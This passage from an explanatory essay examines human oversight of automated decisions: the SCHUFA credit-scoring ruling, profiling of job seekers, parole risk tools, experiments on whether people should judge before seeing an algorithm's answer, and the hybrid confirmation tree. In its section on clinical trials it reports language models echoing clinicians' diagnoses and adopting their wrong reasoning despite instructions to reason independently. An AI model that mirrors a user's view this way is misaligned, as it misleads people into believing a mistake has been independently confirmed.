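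The bank would also need to know which outputs were correct. It can find out whether the people it refused would have repaid only by lending to some of them and accepting the losses. Judging whether the outputs are fair is even harder, because fairness has several definitions and no system can satisfy all of them at once.

*Human oversight done right*, a policy brief on the draft AI Act, recommends giving reviewers feedback on their past decisions. Missing outcomes would also weaken this otherwise sensible proposal. A loan officer, for example, would hear mostly about approved borrowers who defaulted, and might learn only to refuse more people.

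Checklists take much less effort, but they cannot easily show whether oversight works. A checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) covers who is responsible for oversight, at which stages it takes place and whether the overseers have adequate training.

Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest starting with a checklist and running an experiment if the answers are not clear enough. This would spare small firms some of the expense, which might otherwise discourage them from using AI at all. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends recording how often reviewers reject outputs, why, and how long they take, then examining individual cases, because a high correction rate does not prove that the corrections were right. A small bank could do this with its existing files, but it would still need someone better able than the officer to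 judge the officer's decisions.

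## Whether the outcome is settled before the person arrives

A bank that records how often its officers reject the model's outputs learns only about the files that reach an officer. Software may already have turned other applicants away, and careful review by an officer cannot help them because the officer never sees their files. People who consider only the last step can fairly call every decision an officer makes a human one, but those who consider the whole process also want to know how those files reached the officer and what happened to the rest.

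### Five complications

*Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021) describes five complications in applying Article 22 of the GDPR to a decision with several stages, some manual and some automated.

Selective automation occurs when an organisation gives its cases adequate human attention in general but gives some people none. A recruitment case study in *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes a manager who sees each candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. The manager was trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, although a person clicked the button. Two applicants for the same job can therefore fall under different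 rules, and the one who most needs a second look doesn't get it.

Most of the employers the ICO dealt with believed their tools only supported human decisions. The ICO tells them to involve a person meaningfully in the decision on every candidate or to apply the legal safeguards for automated decisions. The law firm Browne Jacobson also warns employers that reviewing only some candidates may not give them the legal protection they expect.

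It can also be unclear which step counts as the decision. Suppose a credit agency scores the electrician, the bank's model combines that score with her income, and an officer signs the refusal. Any of the three steps could be the decision, and the choice affects which company has to justify it to her.

It is also unclear whether a decision must actually harm someone to count as significant, or whether potential harm is enough. Fraud software might check 100,000 bank accounts every night and freeze 20. The bank owes safeguards to all 100,000 customers if possible effects count. If only actual effects count, Article 22 protects just the 20 customers, and only once the software has frozen their accounts.

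Early automation can also rule out some outcomes before a person gets involved. A bank's software might remove van loans from the options for anyone who has traded for less than two years. An officer could then spend an hour properly considering a newly self-employed applicant's circumstances, but could only choose from the remaining products, the best of which might be an expensive overdraft.

Finally, focusing on the last step can distract from earlier steps that influence the choice without removing any option. Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed the article for the law journal Jotwell, considers this perhaps the most significant of the five. She gives the example of people making decisions on insurance, housing or credit with software that infers how much a customer is willing to pay. An insurance agent might be free to quote any premium but still start from the software's figure. Article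 22 does not apply, because a person sets the price.

Other parts of the GDPR still apply. Hildebrandt points out that an organisation needs a legal basis for processing personal data at any stage, and must be open about it. But a statistical pattern drawn from thousands of other customers may not be personal data, so those rules may not cover it. Binns and Veale doubt that courts or regulators will find interpretations of Article 22 that are clear, fair and consistent across many real cases.

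### A shortlist of 300

When software rejects applicants before a recruiter sees them, it limits how many suitable people the recruiter can find. In an invented example, an employer receives 1,000 applications, 200 of them from suitable people, and software passes 300 to a recruiter, including 120 of the suitable ones. The screening is useful, since 40% of the people on the shortlist are suitable, compared with 20% of all applicants. But the software has also rejected 80 suitable people, so even a recruiter who never makes a mistake can find only 120 of the 200, or 60%.

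A more ordinary recruiter, who recognises 80% of suitable people, would find 96 on the shortlist but 160 by reading all 1,000 applications with equal care. Anyone who recognises more than 60% of suitable people would find more of them in the full pile than a perfect recruiter would on the shortlist. But reading the full pile takes more than three times as long, and the recruiter's attention might not last.

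Override statistics would not reveal the loss. The perfect recruiter rejects 180 of the 300 people the software recommended, and this 60% disagreement rate looks like very independent judgment. But none of those rejections helps the 80 people who never reached the recruiter.

If the employer has ten jobs to fill, it may not care, because 120 suitable candidates are more than enough. The 80 good applicants who were screened out have more reason to object, especially if they have something in common. If the software screens out good applicants at random, each is treated a little unfairly but may do better at the next company. If it always screens out people who taught themselves the trade, and other employers use the same product, those people may never get an interview anywhere.

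The employer could ask the recruiter to read a random 70 of the 700 rejected applications. On average, eight of them would come from suitable people. Finding those eight would raise the total only from 120 to 128, but the employer could use the sample to estimate how many good applicants the software was rejecting. The employer could then lengthen the shortlist or change the software before the next round.

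### Choosing from the machine's list

A shortlist can also improve a decision that the person could have made without it. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) studies how often a person picks the best of *n* items when an algorithm ranks them and shows the person the top *k*. The algorithm in effect chooses alone if *k* is 1, and the person does if *k* equals *n*.

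Both make mistakes. In the main version of the model, the probability that either of them produces a particular ranking is proportional to

e^(−φ × d)

where *d* is the number of pairs in the wrong order and φ (phi) measures accuracy. Take three job candidates whose true order is Ann, Ben, Carl. The ranking Ben, Ann, Carl has one pair the wrong way round, and Carl, Ben, Ann has all three. The higher φ is, the rarer such errors become.

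Donahue and colleagues prove that if the person and the algorithm are equally accurate and err independently, a person choosing from the algorithm's top two items always has a better chance of picking the best one than either would alone. They pair each case in which the person corrects the algorithm's mistake with one in which the person overrides its correct choice, by swapping the best item with the one the algorithm wrongly ranked first. The harmful override is never more likely than the correction it is paired with, and is sometimes less likely.

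The gain is modest for three candidates. The table applies their formula to lists of two and shows how often each arrangement picks Ann.

| Algorithm's φ | Person's φ | Algorithm alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 66.5% | 66.5% | 69.3% |
| 1 | 1.3 | 66.5% | 74.2% | 74.3% |
| 1.3 | 1 | 74.2% | 66.5% | 71.4% |

The last two rows use the same two levels of accuracy, but the result is better when the person is the more accurate one. The algorithm only has to keep Ann on the list. It already does so 91% of the time at a φ of 1, and raising φ to 1.3 increases this only to about 94%. The person has the harder task of telling Ann from whoever else is on the list. With the less accurate algorithm, the same improvement in the person raises the chance of choosing Ann, once she is listed, from 76% to 82%.

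According to the last row, an employer that buys excellent software but leaves the final choice to a weaker recruiter gets a worse result than the software would have produced alone. Donahue and colleagues find that a less accurate person can improve a more accurate algorithm's results only when the two are very close in ability, though a more accurate person can benefit from a noticeably worse algorithm.

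This is consistent with the example of the 300 applications. The software in that example discarded 40% of the suitable people, and a person choosing from the list can't exceed the limit it sets, however accurate they are. The model also has a single best item, whereas a recruiter with several jobs to fill may be happy with any suitable candidate.

The benefit depends on the person forming an independent ranking. Donahue and colleagues also model a person anchored on the algorithm's order. If the person treats that order as the truth and adds their own errors, the two together always do worse than the algorithm alone, however long the list. With three candidates and a φ of 1 for both, the chance of picking Ann falls from 69% to 55%. In simulations with weaker anchoring, collaboration could still help, particularly if the list was short. The designer of the screen can therefore partly influence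 the result before the recruiter sees a name, because showing names in random order, without scores, gives the recruiter less to anchor on.

### The SCHUFA case

On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on which step in a chain of this kind was the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit information agency, calculates the probability that people will pay their debts and sends it to banks and other firms. A consumer, called OQ in the court papers, was refused credit on the basis of a SCHUFA score. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, OQ then asked for information about the logic behind the score and for data to be deleted. The dispute reached the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) lists the German state of Hesse as the opposing party and SCHUFA as an intervener.

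The Wiesbaden court asked the CJEU whether calculating such a score was already a solely automated decision under Article 22. In its question, which GRC World Forums' *This EU Court Case Could Expand the GDPR’s ‘Automated Decision-Making’ Rules* reproduces, the court assumed that the agency sends the score to another company, which "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

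SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision. According to the National Law Review, it said any harm to the consumer came from the independent decision of the company that used the score. This is a good argument if the last step is what counts, because SCHUFA neither made nor refused the loan, and the bank could in theory have ignored the score.

The CJEU rejected it. The law firm Noerr reports that the court read the word "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's ability to pay. The court also noted, in a passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". It concluded that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it draws strongly on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person.

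The court wanted to avoid what it called a "lacuna in legal protection". If the bank's refusal were the only decision, SCHUFA could say it had merely prepared that decision, and would owe OQ none of the safeguards for automated decisions. The bank could say an employee had made the decision, and even a helpful bank might be unable to explain a score it had bought from SCHUFA. OQ would then have nobody to ask about the calculation that had in practice determined the outcome.

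Before the judgment, scholars disagreed about such a broad reading. Davis and Schwemer (2023) defended it in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*. They thought it absurd to let an organisation automate freely as long as a person was involved, even if that person made no practical difference. They also pointed to recital 71 of the GDPR, which says that a decision "may include a measure". But they acknowledged that legislators presumably put the word "solely" into Article 22 for a reason, and that it would be redundant if every automated recommendation were a decision.

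The CJEU's test partly answers this objection. A score that the bank treats as one consideration among several can still count as mere preparation, so "solely" keeps its meaning. But lawyers now have to decide what "strongly" means, which requires much the same evidence about how the bank's staff behave.

### What the ruling moves and what it leaves unclear

If the electrician's bank relied on SCHUFA in the same way, the agency would have made a legally significant decision about her before any loan officer opened her file. Unless an exception applied, the agency would be breaking the law by producing the score. If the exception was consent or a contract, she could ask for human intervention at the agency, and someone there might be able to correct the data or the calculation. An officer at the bank can usually only decide how much weight to give the score.

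Under the ruling, human review may still come in time. If officers examine each case and often lend to people with poor scores, the bank may not be drawing strongly on the score, and the agency's calculation may not be a decision. How the bank uses the score therefore shows whether the calculation settled the outcome.

That puts the agency in the odd position of needing to know how its customers behave in order to know its own legal duties. Suppose it sends the same score to two banks. One refuses everyone below a certain value, while the other reads every file and regularly lends to people below that value. The calculation would be a decision about the first bank's applicants but perhaps not about the second's, although the agency did the same work for both.

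The threshold is uncertain too. Refusal "in almost all cases" is an easy example, but a bank that refuses 70% of people with low scores might be relying heavily on the score, or its officers might have found other good reasons in most of those files. It is impossible to tell which from the refusal rate alone. The same difficulty arises at every link in a longer chain, such as when a data broker supplies a rating that the agency uses in its score.

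The law firm Michalsons reports that the CJEU sent OQ's case back to the Wiesbaden court, which had to decide whether an exemption in German law permits such scoring. Treating the score as the decision determines which company must comply with Article 22, but that company may still be legally allowed to automate it.

### Austrian job seekers and later developments

An Austrian dispute raised similar questions about a tool that stays within one public body. According to *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a judgment of Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof), the public employment service (AMS) began developing a statistical model of people's labour market chances in 2016 and planned to make its advisers use it from 1 January 2021. Under internal guidelines, advisers were to discuss with job seekers their wishes, careers, the causes of their unemployment and their chances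 of finding work.

Civil rights organisations protested, and the Austrian data protection authority stopped the project. According to the news site netzpolitik.org, the authority wanted a legal basis for a system that was to assess job seekers' prospects of training. The Federal Administrative Court then overturned the authority's order. The disability association ÖZIV Bundesverband criticised that ruling in a press release, *Heftige Kritik an der Wiedereinführung des AMS-Algorithmus*, because it expected the model to make it considerably harder for disabled people to find work. *Ein Algorithmus für Arbeitslosigkeit?* (Allhutter and Mager, 2021) describes the project while the case was before the Supreme Administrative Court. That court ruled on 21 December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment.

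The employment service would have both calculated the figure and decided what help to offer, so it could not have attributed the decision to another organisation, as SCHUFA and the bank might have done. The relevant part of the SCHUFA judgment is its test of how strongly the later decision depends on the figure. The guidelines suggest that advisers were meant to form their own view in conversation, but an adviser can have a long and sympathetic conversation and still allocate training courses by the figure. It would be more useful to compare the help advisers offered to people with similar scores but different circumstances, since counting conversations would not show whether the figure determined the help.

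*Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes* (Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco, 2025) uses the Austrian case to examine the risks to data protection, transparency and fair procedure when public bodies adopt automated tools in the hope of becoming more efficient and objective.

The CJEU ruled on credit scoring again in 2025, in a case about the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The law firm Keystone Law summarises the ruling as confirming that people are entitled to a genuine explanation of the logic and results of automated decisions. This makes SCHUFA more useful to someone like OQ, because once the score itself counts as a decision, they can demand that explanation from the company that knows how it calculated the score.

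In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act replaced Article 22 with rules that Keystone Law calls more permissive. Employers can automate more, with safeguards, and the test is whether a person was meaningfully involved "in the taking of the decision". Managers and psychologists often help set up the models that score job candidates, but the ICO does not count this as involvement in the decision, because they do the work long before anyone applies and cannot change a particular person's result. The same would apply to the risk manager who sets the bank's cut-off.

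SCHUFA moves the legal decision back only to the point where a machine produces an output about an identifiable person, so it too does not cover the earlier design choices that determine everyone's outputs.

### When staff nearly always agree with the machine

If outcomes are settled before people intervene, we would expect those people to rarely depart from the machine's output. RisCanvi, a system used in Catalan prisons, seems to fit this pattern. It estimates the risk that prisoners will offend again, and prison staff use the estimate when considering parole. Staff don't have to accept it, but AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that their assessments seem to match the algorithm's in the great majority of cases.

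As with the loan officer who never overrides the model, such agreement doesn't by itself prove deference. How strongly it suggests deference depends on how often the outputs are wrong.

Suppose staff change 3% of a system's outputs. If 3% of the outputs are wrong and staff change exactly those, they have corrected every error. If 20% are wrong, they have corrected at most 15% of the errors, even if every change was an improvement. The share of errors corrected cannot exceed the share of outputs changed divided by the share that were wrong. A low rate of disagreement therefore shows that staff are missing most errors if the system is often wrong, but it is little help in judging their work if the system is rarely wrong.

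Knowing how accurate the staff are also helps to interpret how often they agree with a program. If a psychologist and a program each make a yes-or-no prediction correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree in 68% of cases (64% in which both are right and 4% in which both are wrong). If they agree in 97%, their errors are related. The psychologist might be deferring to the program, but both may also have been misled by the same facts in the prison file.

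Some evidence suggests that following RisCanvi can be sensible. According to ICREA's profile of the researcher Carlos Castillo Ocaranza, his team found the tool about as accurate as human experts and more lenient. A prison officer who deferred to it might therefore sometimes favour a release they would otherwise have opposed. In *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022), members of the public, students and professionals predicted whether released prisoners would return to prison within two years for a new crime. A machine-learning version of RisCanvi consistently made their predictions more accurate.

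The Eticas Foundation, which investigates algorithms, cites a Catalan study with data on 410 prisoners released temporarily in 2010. Of those rated as a medium or high risk for violent offences, 42.7% did not reoffend while they were out. A medium rating does not predict that someone will be violent, so these were not all mistakes. The sample also leaves out people the prisons considered too dangerous to release.

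The tool has changed since then, and a later audit by the Spanish firm Dribia, using data from 2015 to 2020, found no serious discrimination by age, gender or nationality. But Euronews (2024) reports that the audit found the algorithm failed to detect that prisoners under 30 who had been violent in prison were likely to reoffend. Prison staff would know about the violence and could correct the estimate, so their rate of agreement with the algorithm for this group would be much more informative than the rate for all prisoners.

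Poland's system for profiling the unemployed involved a person earlier in the process. Between 2014 and 2019, job centre staff interviewed unemployed people at a computer, and the system scored each piece of data from 0 to 8. According to GISWatch, the total determined a person's profile, which fixed the kinds of help they could apply for. HIIG reports that 2% of the unemployed were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that people in the third profile were less likely to receive help, and that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in it.

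In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. An employee who accepted a profile may therefore have had little faith in it. Staff could accept a profile because they trusted the calculation, found changing it too much trouble, or feared having to justify the change, and the records would look the same in each case.

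Employees may also have influenced the result before it was calculated. HIIG notes that the interview sounded open-ended but allowed only fixed answers, with 22 options for the main obstacle to returning to work. Someone who said "I look after my mother and the bus only runs twice a day" would have given at least two possible answers, and an employee who knew the scoring might have chosen the more helpful one. The employee would then have had no reason to change the profile afterwards, so a count of changed profiles would not include this influence.

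## Whether people decide better when they judge before seeing the machine's answer

Experiments can test whether people who agree with a machine are deferring to it. Some people record a judgment before they see the machine's answer, while others see the answer first. If people are assigned to the two groups at random, a difference in their results should come from the order. At the bank, the officer who judges first would approve or refuse the electrician's loan from her file before seeing the model's 12%.

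Judging first might help the officer keep a sound judgment when the model is wrong, but an officer who has committed to an answer may also stick to it when the model is right. Total accuracy depends on both effects and on how often the model is wrong, so it helps to look at right and wrong advice separately.

### Mock verdicts

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 lay people in Spain to judge three criminal cases online: a homicide, a case of threats and a trespass. Each case came with seven witness statements, all pointing to guilt or all pointing to innocence. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

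One group of 76 people saw the AI's rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment on a screen that no longer showed the rating. The other 74 gave their own judgment first, then saw the rating and confirmed or changed it. Both groups rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low.

In the third case, where the AI's rating was wrong, 66% of the people who judged first gave the right answer before they saw the rating, while only 37% of the AI-first group gave it in their final verdicts. The wrong advice clearly spoiled many judgments, but this comparison can't show that judging first protects anyone, because the first group had not yet seen the advice. After seeing it, only 43% of them settled on the right answer, which was close to the AI-first group's 37%. While the rating was on the screen, 34% of the AI-first group had the right answer, and the difference between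 that and 43% was small enough to be due to chance.

Few participants adopted the machine's wrong rating (10 in the judge-first group and 15 in the other). Most of those who answered incorrectly chose "medium" instead (by subtraction, 32 in the judge-first group and 35 in the other). This looks more like anchoring than automation bias.

When the AI was right, seeing its rating early helped. In the AI-first group, 63% judged both of the first two cases correctly, compared with 35% in the judge-first group. Here too, the judge-first group had not yet seen the AI's rating, so the gap shows how much correct advice helped, not what people lost by seeing it later.

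The second experiment had 260 Spanish speakers from several countries, nine cases and clearer witness statements. Participants rated the probability of guilt from 0 (low) to 100, and the AI was wrong in three cases. When the AI was wrong and the witnesses pointed to innocence, people who had not yet seen its rating gave an average of 18, compared with 28 for people who had seen it. When the AI was wrong and the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 for those who had not seen the rating and 71 for those who had. When the AI was right, seeing its rating first no longer gave the advantage found in the first experiment.

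But after the wrong ratings appeared, 31% of the judge-first group and 30% of the AI-first group got all three of those cases right. Judging first had again produced better initial judgments, which many people then abandoned. An organisation could still use those initial judgments if it stored them. If the loan officer wrote "approve" and changed it to "refuse" after seeing the score, a supervisor could look at that file.

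### Choosing food and predicting defaults

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) found a clearer benefit when advice was wrong. The analysis covered 199 people recruited online, who picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in pictures of meals and chose a replacement. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first. They either answered before seeing the suggestion and could then update their answer, had to click to see it, or had to wait 30 seconds for it.

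When the AI was wrong, people who used the three thinking designs picked the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% of those who saw the suggestion immediately and 49% of those who had no AI. But across all questions, people who used the thinking designs and those who saw the suggestion immediately did almost equally well, at 57% and 56%, while people without AI were right 42% of the time.

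If a group does much better on wrong advice but no better overall, it must have lost something on right advice. The averages imply that people who saw the suggestion immediately picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time when the AI was right, and people who had to think first about 67%. (This is a rough calculation from rounded figures.)

The experiment is weaker evidence about order than it first appears, because the 27% combines all three designs, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between them. Making people wait may have worked as well as making them answer first. When the advice was wrong, participants also tended to perform best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so if a bank introduced such a design, its officers might look for ways around it.

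Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested the effect of order on a task closer to the electrician's case. They had 732 online participants predict whether borrowers would default on their loans, and another 1,156 predict whether defendants would be arrested or miss their court date if released before trial. Each participant assessed 40 profiles, rating the risk from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Green and Chen randomly assigned each participant to one of six conditions. In one, participants saw the algorithm's prediction with the profile. In another, they first made their own prediction, then saw the algorithm's and predicted again.

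Green and Chen scored each prediction with a version of the Brier score:

score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if they repaid. Someone who estimated a borrower's risk of default at 20% would score 0.96 if the borrower repaid (1 − 0.2²) and 0.36 if the borrower defaulted (1 − 0.8²).

| Who predicted | Loans | Release before trial |
|---|---|---|
| People without the algorithm | 0.757 | 0.750 |
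| People who saw its prediction first | 0.802 | 0.774 |
| People who predicted first and then updated | 0.813 | 0.782 |
| The algorithm alone | 0.823 | 0.803 |

People who judged before seeing the algorithm's prediction got the best human results in both tasks. Their advantage over people who saw the prediction immediately was statistically significant but small, and neither group did as well as the algorithm. Because the outcomes were probabilities of events, the scores can't be neatly separated into cases where the advice was right and cases where it was wrong.

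Protection against anchoring may explain only part of the benefit. Before seeing the algorithm's answer for a case, people in the judge-first condition already predicted better than people without an algorithm (0.799 compared with 0.757 for loans). These initial predictions already showed about three-quarters of their eventual improvement. Green and Chen think that seeing the algorithm's answers on earlier cases had trained them. A loan officer who commits to a figure before seeing the model's learns a little from each comparison, but if the model is wrong about self-employed applicants, the officer will learn its mistake.

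Judging first also seemed to reduce a racial disparity. When the algorithm predicted a higher risk than people would have, it raised their predictions more for Black defendants than for White ones. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the algorithm) to 1 (following it completely), its influence was 0.38 higher for Black defendants when people saw its prediction immediately and 0.07 higher when they judged first. Part of this difference may arise because Green and Chen measured influence against people's own first answers when they judged first, but against other people's average answers when they didn't. People did not rely on the algorithm more when its predictions were better in either condition. Similarly, Sele and Chugunova's participants corrected large and small errors about equally often.

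### Radiologists and dog X-rays

Lay people on a website may behave differently from professionals doing their own work. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each examined X-rays of 40 dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI tool gave a confidence level for every finding and flagged those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw these results together with the X-rays. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing them and could then revise it.

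The radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses after seeing the AI's answers. When their provisional answer differed from the AI's, they switched about 5% of the time. The AI's flags had more influence on radiologists who saw them from the start, who marked flagged findings as present 71% of the time, compared with 65% in the judge-first group.

To compare the effects of right and wrong advice, Fogliato and colleagues focused on the findings where they expected radiologists to disagree least, because the right answer was the majority view of 10 to 13 experts, which was unreliable for the other findings. When the AI was right about these findings, radiologists were correct 96% of the time if they saw its answer immediately and 94% if they judged first. When it was wrong, they were correct 62% and 66% of the time. If these differences are real, seeing the answer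 immediately gives better results as long as the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time, because it raises accuracy by two points when the AI is right and lowers it by four when the AI is wrong. With so few radiologists, however, the differences could be due to chance.

Overall accuracy was 91% for the AI-first group, 90% for the judge-first group and 94% for the AI alone. High accuracy was easy to reach because only about 7% of the possible findings were present. A radiologist who marked everything as absent in every dog would have been right about 93% of the time but missed every finding that was present. The groups' rates of missed findings are more informative, and they were also close, at 16% and 17%.

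Making a provisional diagnosis took no measurable extra time, and both groups averaged a little over three minutes per X-ray. However, the radiologists who judged first found the AI less useful, and when they disagreed with it they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. This side effect is worrying because a disagreement with a fairly good machine is when a colleague might help. The effect of order was weaker for findings that needed urgent care, perhaps because the radiologists looked harder at these anyway.

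Other experiments have found no effect. Fogliato and colleagues mention an earlier study by Fogliato and others, in which lay people predicted whether offenders would be rearrested, that detected neither anchoring nor a difference in performance between the two orders. In *Anchor-In-The-Loop*, Suffel (2026) plans to test order together with warnings about the system's accuracy, using a forecasting task inspired by aviation, but has published only the design so far.

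### When the machine reads the person's answer

In all these experiments, the AI produced the same answer whether or not the person had already judged the case. This is also true of the bank's credit model, which never receives the officer's notes. A chatbot given those notes may change its answer to match them.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 clinicians diagnose cases with the help of a specially adapted language model, which gave its opinion either before or after the clinician's. The AI then wrote a synthesis of where the two agreed and disagreed. According to a published summary, accuracy was 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% for clinicians who used conventional resources. The AI's help mattered more than the order, and the three-point gap between the two orders is small for a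 trial of this size.

The order did change what the AI wrote. *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* (The Brighter Side of News) reports a check of 58 cases from the trial. When the AI answered second, its output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it answered first, even though it was instructed to reason independently.

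In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving a model a clinician's reasoning does any harm. They ran simulations with 61 difficult published cases and eight language models in 21 configurations. Each model suggested diagnoses from the case description alone, then again after receiving a clinician's reasoning. When an expert's reasoning included the right diagnosis, the models listed it 20 percentage points more often on average, though some may just have copied it. When the clinician's reasoning left out the right diagnosis, the models listed it about 5 points less often. The older model GPT-4o lost 30 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing when it had more time to reason. Telling three of the models that the clinician was uncertain recovered much of their lost accuracy.

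A doctor who judges first and then asks such a system for a second opinion may therefore have their own opinion repeated to them. If the doctor was wrong, this apparent agreement is worse than no second opinion, because it makes the mistake look confirmed. An organisation can avoid the problem by having the AI answer before it receives the person's view and hiding that answer until the person has judged the case.

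### The hybrid confirmation tree

When a person and a machine judge a case separately, it still has to be decided who should settle any disagreement. In the experiments on the order of judgments, the person who had just judged the case also decided whether to accept the machine's answer, and usually decided badly. Agudo and colleagues suggest having someone else, such as an auditor or a committee, settle disagreements.

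In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) examine an arrangement of this kind, which they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge a case without seeing each other's answer. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person decides. The AI's answer therefore becomes final only if at least one person has reached the same answer independently.

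Berger and colleagues compared the tree with the usual arrangement, in which an AI advises the person who decides. They reanalysed ten existing datasets, with over 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions in colonoscopies, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. For each case, they took the answers people had given without advice, paired every person with every other, and worked out what the tree would have decided.

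The tree did better than the adviser arrangement in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 on average, although the improvement in judging beer reviews was unlikely to matter in practice. The tree needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

Berger and colleagues also looked at 16 variants in which the AI explained its advice. The tree was better in 11 of them, about equal in two and worse in three. The three worse results came from a task that involved recognising fake hotel reviews. People were right only 51% of the time on this task without help, which is close to guessing, so a second person was poorly placed to judge disagreements.

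When the AI was right, the tree was correct about 10 percentage points more often than people with an AI adviser, but when the AI was wrong, the tree was correct about 12 points less often. The tree was correct more often overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

The way each arrangement handled disagreements explains this pattern. People who disagreed with the AI tended to keep their own answer, whether or not the AI was right. They adopted its advice only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. The second person in the tree had no earlier answer to defend, and sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right but rejected its answer only 47% of the time when it was wrong.

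In at least two of the datasets, on deepfakes and rearrests, the people with an adviser had also judged before seeing the machine's answer, so judging first can't explain the tree's success there. That success seems to come from not asking people to reconsider their own answers and from consulting an extra person. Berger and colleagues don't separate these two causes. A fairer test might also give the adviser arrangement a second person for difficult cases.

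The second people in this analysis also did not know that they were settling a disagreement, since each had only answered the question. A loan officer who receives a file because a colleague's answer differs from the model's knows the case is difficult and may guess which answer was the model's. A bank could reduce this problem by mixing disputed files with ordinary ones and hiding both earlier answers.

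### A worked example with 1,000 loan applications

Suppose that loan officers are right 70% of the time, the model is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Every decision is a simple yes or no. (The percentages are invented.) The tree produces these results:

| First officer | Model | Share of cases | What happens | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56% | They agree | 56.0% |
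| Right | Wrong | 14% | The second officer decides | 9.8% |
| Wrong | Right | 24% | The second officer decides | 16.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6% | They agree | 0% |

The second officer is also right 70% of the time, so 70% of the disputed cases are decided correctly. In total, the tree produces the right decision in 82.6% of cases, more than an officer or the model alone. The second officer has to decide 38% of cases.

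If officers see the model's advice and accept it 90% of the time when it is right, but reject it only 40% of the time when it is wrong, they get 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80% of decisions right, the same as the model alone. With 1,000 applications, using the tree would produce 26 more right decisions but require 380 more reviews, or about 15 for each additional right decision. The bank might reasonably decide that this is too expensive for a van loan.

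The comparison depends on how officers use advice. In Berger and colleagues' formula, an officer who already agrees with the model keeps that answer, so accepting or rejecting advice matters only in the 38% of cases where the two disagree. If officers accepted 90% of right advice and rejected 40% of wrong advice in those cases, they would reach 83.2% and slightly outperform the tree. At the average rates Berger and colleagues measured, 34% and 80%, they would reach only about 75%. A bank whose officers were unusually good at taking advice would have little reason to adopt the tree.

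The tree also loses much of its benefit if people and the model make the same mistakes. This is likely in lending, because both may misread the same figure in the same form. Let *m* be the model's accuracy, *a* the officers' accuracy when the model is right, and *b* their accuracy when it is wrong. If the two officers' errors are otherwise independent, the tree's accuracy is

m × [1 − (1 − a)²] + (1 − m) × b²

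The tree gives the right decision whenever at least two of the three judgments, the model's and the two officers', are right. With *m* at 0.8 and both *a* and *b* at 0.7, the formula again gives 82.6%.

Now suppose that the model's mistakes tend to occur in files that also confuse people. Officers are right 75% of the time when the model is right but only 50% of the time when it is wrong, so they are still right 70% of the time overall. The tree now gets exactly 80% of decisions right, the same as the model alone, but the bank would still pay for a second officer to review 300 of every 1,000 applications.

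Shared errors also increase the number of mistakes that nobody looks at again. The officer and the model agree on a wrong answer in 6% of files in the independent case and in 10% with the shared errors. If the first officer misses the mistake in the electrician's income figure, the officer and the model will both refuse her and no second officer will see the file. The bank would have to recheck a random sample of the agreed decisions to find such errors.

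### Breast screening

Berger and colleagues ask whether occasionally consulting a second radiologist in mammography would justify its cost by catching cancers earlier and sparing healthy women unnecessary follow-up tests.

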